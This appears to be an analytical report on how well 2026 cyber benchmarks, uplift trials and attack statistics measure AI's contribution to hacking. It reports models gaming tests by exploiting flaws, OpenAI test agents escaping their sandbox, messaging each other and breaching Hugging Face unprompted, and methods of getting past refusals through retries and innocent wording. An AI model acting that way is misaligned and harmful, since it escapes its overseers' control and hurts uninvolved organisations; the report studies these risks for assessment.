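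The example starts from a model that AISI has described as below the cyber frontier, so the best models of the time would have had longer horizons. Even if the starting horizon were doubled, the faster trend would have reached only about an hour and a half by April 2026. AISI tested Mythos Preview that month, and it completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours.

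AISI says that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". METR uses an exponential because it fits past results better than a straight line or a hyperbola does, and because METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where growth might level off. But a curve that is about to flatten looks much like an exponential beforehand, so extending the line requires assuming that whatever has driven progress so far will continue at the same pace.

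### What makes the fit unreliable

The most serious problem in 2026 was that the tests had become too easy for the models. Testers can't estimate a model's time horizon unless it fails some tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of these six every time, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

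Suppose a model passes six tasks of ten hours each, and b in the formula is 1. If the model's 50% horizon were ten hours, the chance of six passes would be about 1.6%. It would be 56% for a horizon of 100 hours and 94% for 1,000 hours. The results therefore nearly rule out a ten-hour horizon, but they are weak evidence for choosing between 100 hours and 1,000. Running the same six tasks more often would not help much, because it would not show how the model does on harder tasks.

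METR has the same difficulty. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the upper end of what those tasks could measure. Some public benchmarks are no longer informative about the best models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

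Adding longer tasks can change the trend as well as extend it. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the drop of a fifth is substantial, and most of it may come from the choice of tasks.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another weak point, especially for long tasks, which are expensive to time. AISI has few timings for its six longest tasks. If every estimate were twice the true time, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But if the errors grow with task length, the doubling time will be wrong too. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for eight-hour ones, and the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in 15 months.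 The measured rise is three doublings, or one every five months. The true rise is only from one hour to four, which is two doublings, or one every seven and a half months.

The choice of start date can matter more than either of these problems. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 197 days when fitted to all years and 131 days when fitted from 2023. From a starting horizon of 16 minutes, the Lyptus rate fitted from 2019 gives a horizon of about an hour and a half after two years, while the rate fitted from 2024 gives almost five hours. AISI's estimates also seem to cover different periods, so the drop from eight months to 4.7 partly reflects a later start as well as newer models. A good reason to start in late 2024 is that reasoning models worked differently from earlier ones. But an analyst who looks for a point where the line gets steeper will usually find one, and a later start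 leaves fewer models to fit.

A horizon also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. AISI keeps its token limit so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But with the limit, the published horizons understate what the models can do, probably most of all for new models, which make better use of extra tokens.

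Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a limit of ten million tokens instead of two million. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress on the Lyptus trend since 2024. Some of the gain may have come from the second try rather than the extra tokens, because Lyptus did not rerun the tasks the model had already passed, which it might have failed the second time.

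Better scaffolds can have a similar effect. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos completed a break-in. A cheap piece of software around the other models then closed the gap. A ranking made with one simple scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker with a better one could do.

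Finally, testers have to decide what counts as success. Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, counting such cheating as failure gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The decision is even harder in hacking tests, because skilled attackers also find ways in that the designers did not foresee.

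## How well do test results carry over to real attacks?

A perfectly accurate time horizon would still describe only what a model can do in a test. Before a high score leads to extra harm, five things have to be true:

- The skill works on defended systems, where alarms go off and people respond to them.
- Attackers can get the model, or one nearly as good, without safeguards that stop them.
- They choose it over the methods they already use.
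- A lack of that skill was what held them back.
- Defenders don't cancel the gain, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws first.

If any of these assumptions is completely false, test scores can rise for years without leading to more victims. More often, each is partly true. For example, attackers may have to use a model that is six months behind, and defenders may fix most of the flaws but not all.

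### The case against treating scores as risk

In February 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at the technology company Cisco, argued that success on hacking tasks, which researchers have often presented as direct evidence of danger, leaves most of a risk assessment undone. A full assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. It does not show whether they will adopt the model or how much damage will follow.

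They argue that attackers adopt a tool if it makes existing work cheaper, lets them attack many more targets at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw a caution from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. More than 7,700 publications on the subject cite a single 2013 paper. Yet the pair knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used a mathematically computed adversarial example to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simple, such as wearing a mask.

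A benchmark can also test the wrong skill. Researchers have measured how convincing AI-written phishing emails are, but security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would gain little from an AI that writes more convincing emails.

To show what difference a full assessment makes, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 innocent-sounding technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered at least 90% of them, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge but didn't greatly reduce costs or enable much larger campaigns.

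The evidence from 2026 concerns agents rather than chatbots, and it supports the opposite conclusion about cost and scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed lower costs largely to widely available agent frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

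| Reason to adopt a tool | Chatbots, as judged in February 2025 | Agents, on evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | No significant reduction | Lower, with cheap models and ready-made frameworks |
| More targets at once | No dramatic change | Greater speed, scale and persistence |
| Less expertise needed | Some help, but not enough for complete novices | Ready-made frameworks widely available |
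| Better evasion of defences | No change | Little sign of improvement |

The list of reasons has therefore held up better than the rating of moderate risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that the risk would rise considerably if openly available tools automated the later stages of ransomware attacks. By the summer of 2026, an agent had carried out those stages in the JadePuffer case.

They also discussed the main objection to their argument: nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They replied that researchers have limited time and need to set priorities. That is reasonable, but a capability that attackers ignore one year can become attractive the next if somebody packages it well.

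The NCSC also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. Those attackers may have been short of labour, since skill was apparently not their main constraint. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that scarce labour has forced criminals to choose between tailoring attacks to a few valuable targets and launching generic attacks on thousands. An agent can tailor attacks to the many organisations that were previously not worth the effort, and the campaign can still be profitable if most attempts fail.

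A 1% success rate would look like failure on a benchmark, but it might still attract criminals. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. If an attacker paid that for every attempt and one in a hundred worked, each success would cost $16,800, while the lowest ransom demand in the 2025 extortion campaign was $75,000. The attacker would also have other expenses, and many victims would refuse to pay.

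### Alarms and defenders

Most tests leave out the people who would try to stop an attack. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the Zero Energy range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. However, the range also had no careless users or forgotten old systems, which probably made it harder to attack, since both give real attackers extra ways in.

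Alarms matter most in long attacks. The Last Ones, AISI's easier company network, takes 32 steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, the figure would be 72%. The range has no defenders to alert, so a model that completes it every time could have either rate. A real criminal who sets off an alarm may lose access to the network or even go to prison, but an agent in a test can try again.

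The security firm Irregular tests evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short tasks in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. This suggests that models have become much better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection.

Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reserves the "Critical" rating in its safety framework for models that can break into such targets without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI nonetheless said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

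Old tasks can inflate scores too. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model would do on newly disclosed flaws.

A few researchers have begun to add defenders to their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending them. The attacker had an hour to capture as many "flags" (pieces of hidden data that prove access) as it could.

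| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | None |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | None |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much incoming traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers, which at a real company would shut out customers too. The defenders also had administrator access to the machines, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues seem to have run each setup only once or a few times.

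Results varied more on two professional training ranges, where the defender knew the network and had a 30-minute head start. On a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a simulated company network, the defender cut the number of machines taken over by about half and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. When a smaller model defended that network, it noticed the intrusion ten times sooner but locked itself out and failed to replace the stolen passwords. Early detection was of little use without a competent response, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

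AISI has run a test under conditions closer to ordinary working ones. It had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems, which were not designed to test models. The copy had the same detection tools as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing, though finding a weakness is only one part of an attack.

### Why tests can also understate the danger

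Some test conditions restrict a model more than an attacker would. For example, tests may limit how many tokens a model can use, but an attacker can pay for more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit on AISI's time-horizon tasks. AISI's earlier range tests went up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that.

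Attackers can also spend months improving the software around a model, whereas AISI uses a simple scaffold for its time-horizon tests. Attackers can use several models together and step in when an agent gets stuck. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models on Zero Energy could help a human attacker. An agent that completes 30 steps and then stops has failed a test of autonomy, but it may have done most of a successful attack if a skilled person can finish the rest.

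An average success rate can also be misleading because an attacker needs only one success. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its chance of success is 30% each time, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the victim. If one does, the attacker can often move on to another victim, as the attacker in the FortiGate case did.

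Safety precautions have recently made tests less like real attacks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI used to give some agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, AISI paused its riskiest tests, and it tightened internet access before resuming most of its work in the autumn. The decision was sensible, but a model that cannot look up documentation or download a tool may do worse in a test than in a real attack.

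Safeguards can distort results in either direction. AISI turned them off for Zero Energy, so its results show what someone could do with an unrestricted version of the model, which few attackers have. With safeguards on, a test mostly measures how well the testers can get around refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give a 51% chance of getting an answer. The real chance could be lower if OpenAI notices the attempts and restricts the account, or higher if the user learns from each refusal.

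Refusal rates also depend on how openly malicious the requests are. The three chatbots that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested complied with 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in an existing set of cybercrime prompts, but answered at least 90% of the innocent-sounding questions. An attacker who breaks a job into ordinary technical questions may therefore rarely be refused.

Attackers can also use models whose developers impose fewer limits, though these are usually weaker. For instance, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models on hacking. But if attackers can get a model equivalent to today's best several months later, testing today's best model shows roughly what they will have then, even if today's safeguards work perfectly.

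### Flaws in real software

Flaws that AI finds in widely used programs are useful evidence because no tester planted them and other people can check them. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep project announced what it called the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable error in how a widely used program handles memory. The finding showed that an agent could do this outside benchmarks, but a single flaw is little evidence of how reliably it could do so again.

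Within two years, reliability and volume were no longer in doubt. In spring 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

| Result of the check | Number | Share of those checked |
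|---|---|---|
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

Anthropic calculated that, at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical. This assumes the findings already checked were typical. If the reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the final number will be lower. But even if every unchecked finding were wrong or trivial, 1,094 serious flaws would remain, which is enough to show that the model's skill carries over to real code.

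To turn a confirmed flaw into an attack, someone still has to write a working exploit, find an organisation that runs the vulnerable program in an exposed way, and get something of value once inside. The people with access to Mythos Preview were mostly defenders. According to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Anthropic had limited the preview to about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The count of flaws therefore shows what defenders gained. Criminals or states would gain from the same capability only if they had a similar model and exploited a flaw before its users installed a fix. The count also doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers already knew about or could have found by hand.

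Anthropic warned of an interim period in which people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. By the autumn, software companies were fixing them at a record rate. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Google's count of exploited zero-days doubled to 22 in August, but that is far fewer than the number of fixes.

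This fits the hopeful view that defenders are cancelling much of the attackers' gain. It also fits a delay before attacks increase, since attackers can study a published fix and then attack everyone who has not installed it. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later, but this does not show which explanation is right, because attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway. In that case, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise much faster than the total number of attacks.

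The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects the balance to favour attackers for now. He warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker suffers little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that makes the same mistake causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, as happened with the AI defenders that made every server unreachable.

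### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. This is the clearest case of skills shown in tests working against a real company.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used previously unknown flaws in an internal OpenAI server to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they began looking for the answers on other companies' systems.

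One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the following days, agents exploited two zero-days in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained limited private data and more credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits.

The breach shows that agents can find new flaws in a working company's systems and combine them into a long attack, even when defenders have every reason to stop it. That is stronger evidence than any cyber range provides, though it comes from only one company. The breach also seems to have been unusual. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, but in most of the summer's incidents the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

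Most tests leave out alarms. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring did flag the intrusion, but only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through several groups of servers. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards meant to stop attackers slowed this work, because commercial models refused to process logs full of attack commands, so staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

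Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. If a leading AI company can overlook such activity for weeks, a test with an alert and well-prepared defender may underestimate how well an agent would do against an ordinary business.

A criminal could not easily have repeated the attack at the time, because the main model was not available outside OpenAI and agents from many separate test runs had pooled their discoveries and computing power. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. That figure applies to models that attack without being asked, so it does not show how well the same measures would stop someone who asks for an attack.

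No criminal or state gained anything from the breach, so it cannot show how much attackers gain from AI. Estimating that would require knowing how far a particular group could get with a comparable model on its own budget, and how far it would get without the model. Skilled people might have found the same flaws by hand, given enough time.

When Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had broken in. It wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Until then, anyone counting criminal attacks by autonomous AI would have had good reason to include this breach, even though it came from a test that had gone wrong.

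## Has uplift been measured directly?

Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers who have AI with similar attackers who don't. Only one published study seems to have done this with random assignment, a trial run by the research institute RAND for AISI. Most of the effects it found were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The trial used chatbots from 2025, and by the time RAND published it in May 2026, newer agents could complete the same challenges almost unaided.

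Statistics on real attacks are more current and cover many more victims, but nobody can reliably tell which attacks depended on AI and which would have happened anyway.

### The RAND trial

In a randomised trial, researchers give a randomly chosen half of the volunteers access to AI. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare the two groups' success rates. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, but random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups. A large difference in success rates in a large trial is therefore probably due to the AI.

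*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a study in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The models tested included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps people below expert level, so the researchers compared novices with participants who had a technical background.

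The challenges included three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, which is good evidence that the chatbots of the time did not give a large uplift on those tasks. The results on the easiest chain were less clear.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
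| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimated effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed, but AI may still have had an effect. If 20% of 40 novices finished without AI and 38% of another 40 finished with it, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −2 to 38 points. That result would be compatible with no uplift or with a near tripling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference, the researchers would need about 96 novices in each group, which is more people than the whole RAND trial had.

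Another problem is that the speed figures cover only people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If AI helps weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI are less skilled on average than those without it, and the true gain in speed for any one person could be larger than 2.2 times.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them at every step. If so, chatbots might mainly increase the number of people who try hacking.

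Safeguards also reduced the measured effect. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

### Agents attempt the same challenges

RAND's researchers returned to the challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

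This is more informative than an ordinary benchmark result because people without AI had attempted the same tasks. Participants had eight hours for challenges that the agents finished in less than an hour. If novices could get the same results from an agent, uplift on the hardest chains would be close to 100 percentage points.

Sperisen and colleagues think anyone able to install Claude Code could do this. They are probably right about many people, but they did not give the agent to a random half of a group of novices and compare the results. Their own staff supervised the runs, and one model built on progress another model had already made on the target.

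A trial like RAND's can go out of date quickly, because researchers need months to recruit people, run the sessions and analyse the results. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the follow-up describes AI capabilities as of April 2026. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for cyber tasks more than triples in those eight months. Researchers could keep up better by using one no-AI group as the baseline for several generations of models, as RAND in effect did.

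### Contests and other comparisons

Hacking contests provide larger samples. In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams did worse with AI.

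RAND's estimates, by contrast, show larger gains for novices. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot can explain the basics to a beginner, while an agent may be most useful to someone who notices its mistakes. But if teams chose whether to use agents, the elite teams that used them may have been better prepared in other ways. The contest is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

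Other research on people and AI in hacking contests has not measured uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyzes 2,299 chat messages to see how contestants worked with an AI assistant the researchers had built for them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a novice who had AI help with people who had attempted a national hacking challenge. The study had no similar novice working without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the person rather than the AI.

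At least one controlled study has looked at defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people sorted phishing emails from genuine ones and 24 people looked for signs of intrusion. With a language model's help, the first group raised fewer false alarms and the second missed fewer intrusions. Some of the benefit remained when participants went back to working alone. Both groups were small, and the exercises were short.

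Trials of this kind are more common in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists at least six studies with human participants on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks since 2023. One of the most careful, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either a language model or only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards.

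The biology trial found no significant difference on its main measure. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely. A trial without a significant result can still be useful because it limits how large the uplift could be. The control group had internet access, which is close to the "best non-AI tools" baseline that uplift requires.

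### A fraud test without people

A large evaluation by AISI staff covers crimes closer to those most victims experience. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. They wrote sequences of 12 prompts that followed each crime from planning to expansion. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, and others asked for the same information under an innocent pretext.

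Across 20,088 evaluations, another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures whether the answer contains material a criminal could use immediately. "Information access" measures whether it provides more than a web search would. On both scales, a 1 means a refusal or no response. For actionability, a 2 means generic information and a 4 means the material is ready to use.

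| Share of answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Low score (1 or 2), all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| High score (4 or more), all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| High score, "uncensored" models | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The two "uncensored" models are open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. They are small and not especially capable, so their higher scores suggest that many of the other models' low scores reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

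The 88.5% figure also depends on the mix of prompts. Innocent wording raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points, so a sensible criminal would always use it. The average therefore includes many requests that real criminals would have little reason to make. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled attempts to get around the safeguards might have raised the scores further.

A criminal can also ignore the bad answers. If each answer had an independent 5.6% chance of being ready to use, a sequence of 12 prompts would produce at least one such answer about half the time. At the uncensored models' rate of 22.5%, it would do so about 95% of the time. Real answers are not independent, because a model that refuses one prompt will often refuse the next, so these figures are probably too high.

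Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provide "relatively minimal uplift for fraud and cybercrime through information provision". This conclusion covers only the uplift that comes from providing information. The evaluation measured what the models were willing and able to write, and it included no criminals, no victims and no group working without AI. The comparison with web search relied on experts' judgement of what a search would turn up, and the researchers recommend adding a real comparison in future.

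An answer's score can be a poor measure of uplift. A romance scam script may score highly but be of little value to a gang that already has twenty. A scammer who needs no advice may still gain a lot from a model that helps keep up 50 conversations at once, even if its answers score poorly. To measure uplift in this case, researchers would have to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and count how many convincing conversations each group could keep going.

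### What the attack statistics show

National and industry statistics count real attacks, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a trial, but they have no comparison group of attackers without AI. People usually compare the numbers with earlier ones instead, and attribute a rise to AI if it came after AI improved. This inference is valid only if nothing else that affects the numbers changed over the same period.

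Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2025 total is about eight a month. Otto reported a rise in 2026 to 11 a month, and then to 22 in August. If there were 11 in every month from January to July, attackers had used about 99 by the end of August, almost as many as in all of 2023, the record year.

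Chance could explain some of the August jump. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing 22 or more in at least one of eight months. But attackers often need several flaws for one attack, and analysts tend to find those flaws together. If zero-days always came in pairs, the chance would be about 18%. August alone is therefore weak evidence of a new trend, though the rise from eight to 11 a month makes a trend more believable.

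The count can also rise because analysts get better at finding flaws, so that the same number of attacks produces a higher count. Charrier and colleagues note that in 2025 researchers found complete chains of flaws more often, where previously they might have found only one flaw in a chain. Google also revises its figures as it learns of past incidents. Other errors lower the count, since many attacks on routers and similar devices leave little evidence, and makers of commercial spyware have become better at hiding.

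Defenders' use of AI makes the statistics even harder to interpret. Google's Chrome team uses Gemini to find and fix flaws, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases in June. It had fixed 1,036 in the previous 23 releases, over two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026). A company that examines its code this closely is also more likely to discover flaws that attackers were already using.

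*Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that disclosures of new flaws across the software industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Some of this increase may have occurred because attackers had more published flaws to choose from. A security company's AI agent found one such flaw, in BeyondTrust software, so AI contributed to the attacks that followed even if none of the attackers used it. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

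Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to fast attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". This is hard to reconcile with Google's other figures. If about 99 of the 141 exploited flaws were zero-days, compared with 90 of 127 in 2025, then zero-days account for roughly 70% of the increase in the monthly rate. Google may define the two series differently, or it may have revised the August count upwards before November. Either would be a reason not to combine the figures into an estimate of uplift.

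### Faster attacks with other causes

Mandiant's annual report summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It mostly gives percentages and averages from Mandiant's own cases, so it cannot show whether the total number of break-ins or ransomware attacks rose. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) and *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) describe several large changes, most of which have good explanations that do not involve AI.

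| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Explanation other than attackers' AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | About −7 days | A larger share of zero-days; better evidence of early attacks |
| Median time for one criminal group to hand access to another | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Groups now prepare the handover in advance |
| Median time before a victim learns of a break-in | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | More espionage and North Korean worker cases |
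| Share of break-ins that began with email phishing | 14% (2024) | 6% | Better filters; a shift to phone calls |
| Share of ransomware cases that began with an earlier break-in | 15% (2024) | 30% | More cooperation between criminal groups |

The negative number in the first row means that attackers exploited a flaw, on average, a week before the vendor released a patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure. This average can fall without attackers getting faster if zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws. Suppose attackers use zero-days 30 days before the patch on average, and other flaws 20 days after it. The average is zero if 40% of exploited flaws are zero-days, and it falls to −7 days if that share rises to 54%. The decline also began years before capable language models existed, so analysts would first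 have to work out how far the average would have fallen without AI to estimate AI's effect.

Mandiant attributes the shorter handover time to closer cooperation between criminals, although it could be mistaken for evidence of attacks at machine speed. The group that breaks in now installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in, instead of selling access later on an underground market.

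The falling share of break-ins that began with email phishing doesn't rule out uplift, even though phishing is one of the tasks for which AI has seemed most useful. The number of these break-ins could have risen while their share fell, and criminals may have moved to phone calls, which made up 11% of cases in 2025. The figures also leave out phishing attacks that Mandiant never investigated.

Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that the company did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures. His account is informed because Mandiant's staff see the victims' systems, but it covers a period before most of the agent attacks of 2026.

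Data on AI users has a similar gap. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a large annual study of security breaches, includes part of Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts. Everyone in that analysis used AI, so it can show how attackers use models but not how well they would have done without AI.

Figures on financial losses are even less direct evidence of uplift. Mai and colleagues cite British estimates that romance fraud costs victims £106 million a year and that fraud by impersonating executives costs an average of more than £10,000 per case. Neither figure separates losses that involved AI from those that did not. Even a sharp rise in losses might reflect more reporting, more online payments or larger individual thefts.

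### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security firm Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper claimed that AI-enabled groups had carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, but this claim was wrong, or at least unsupported.

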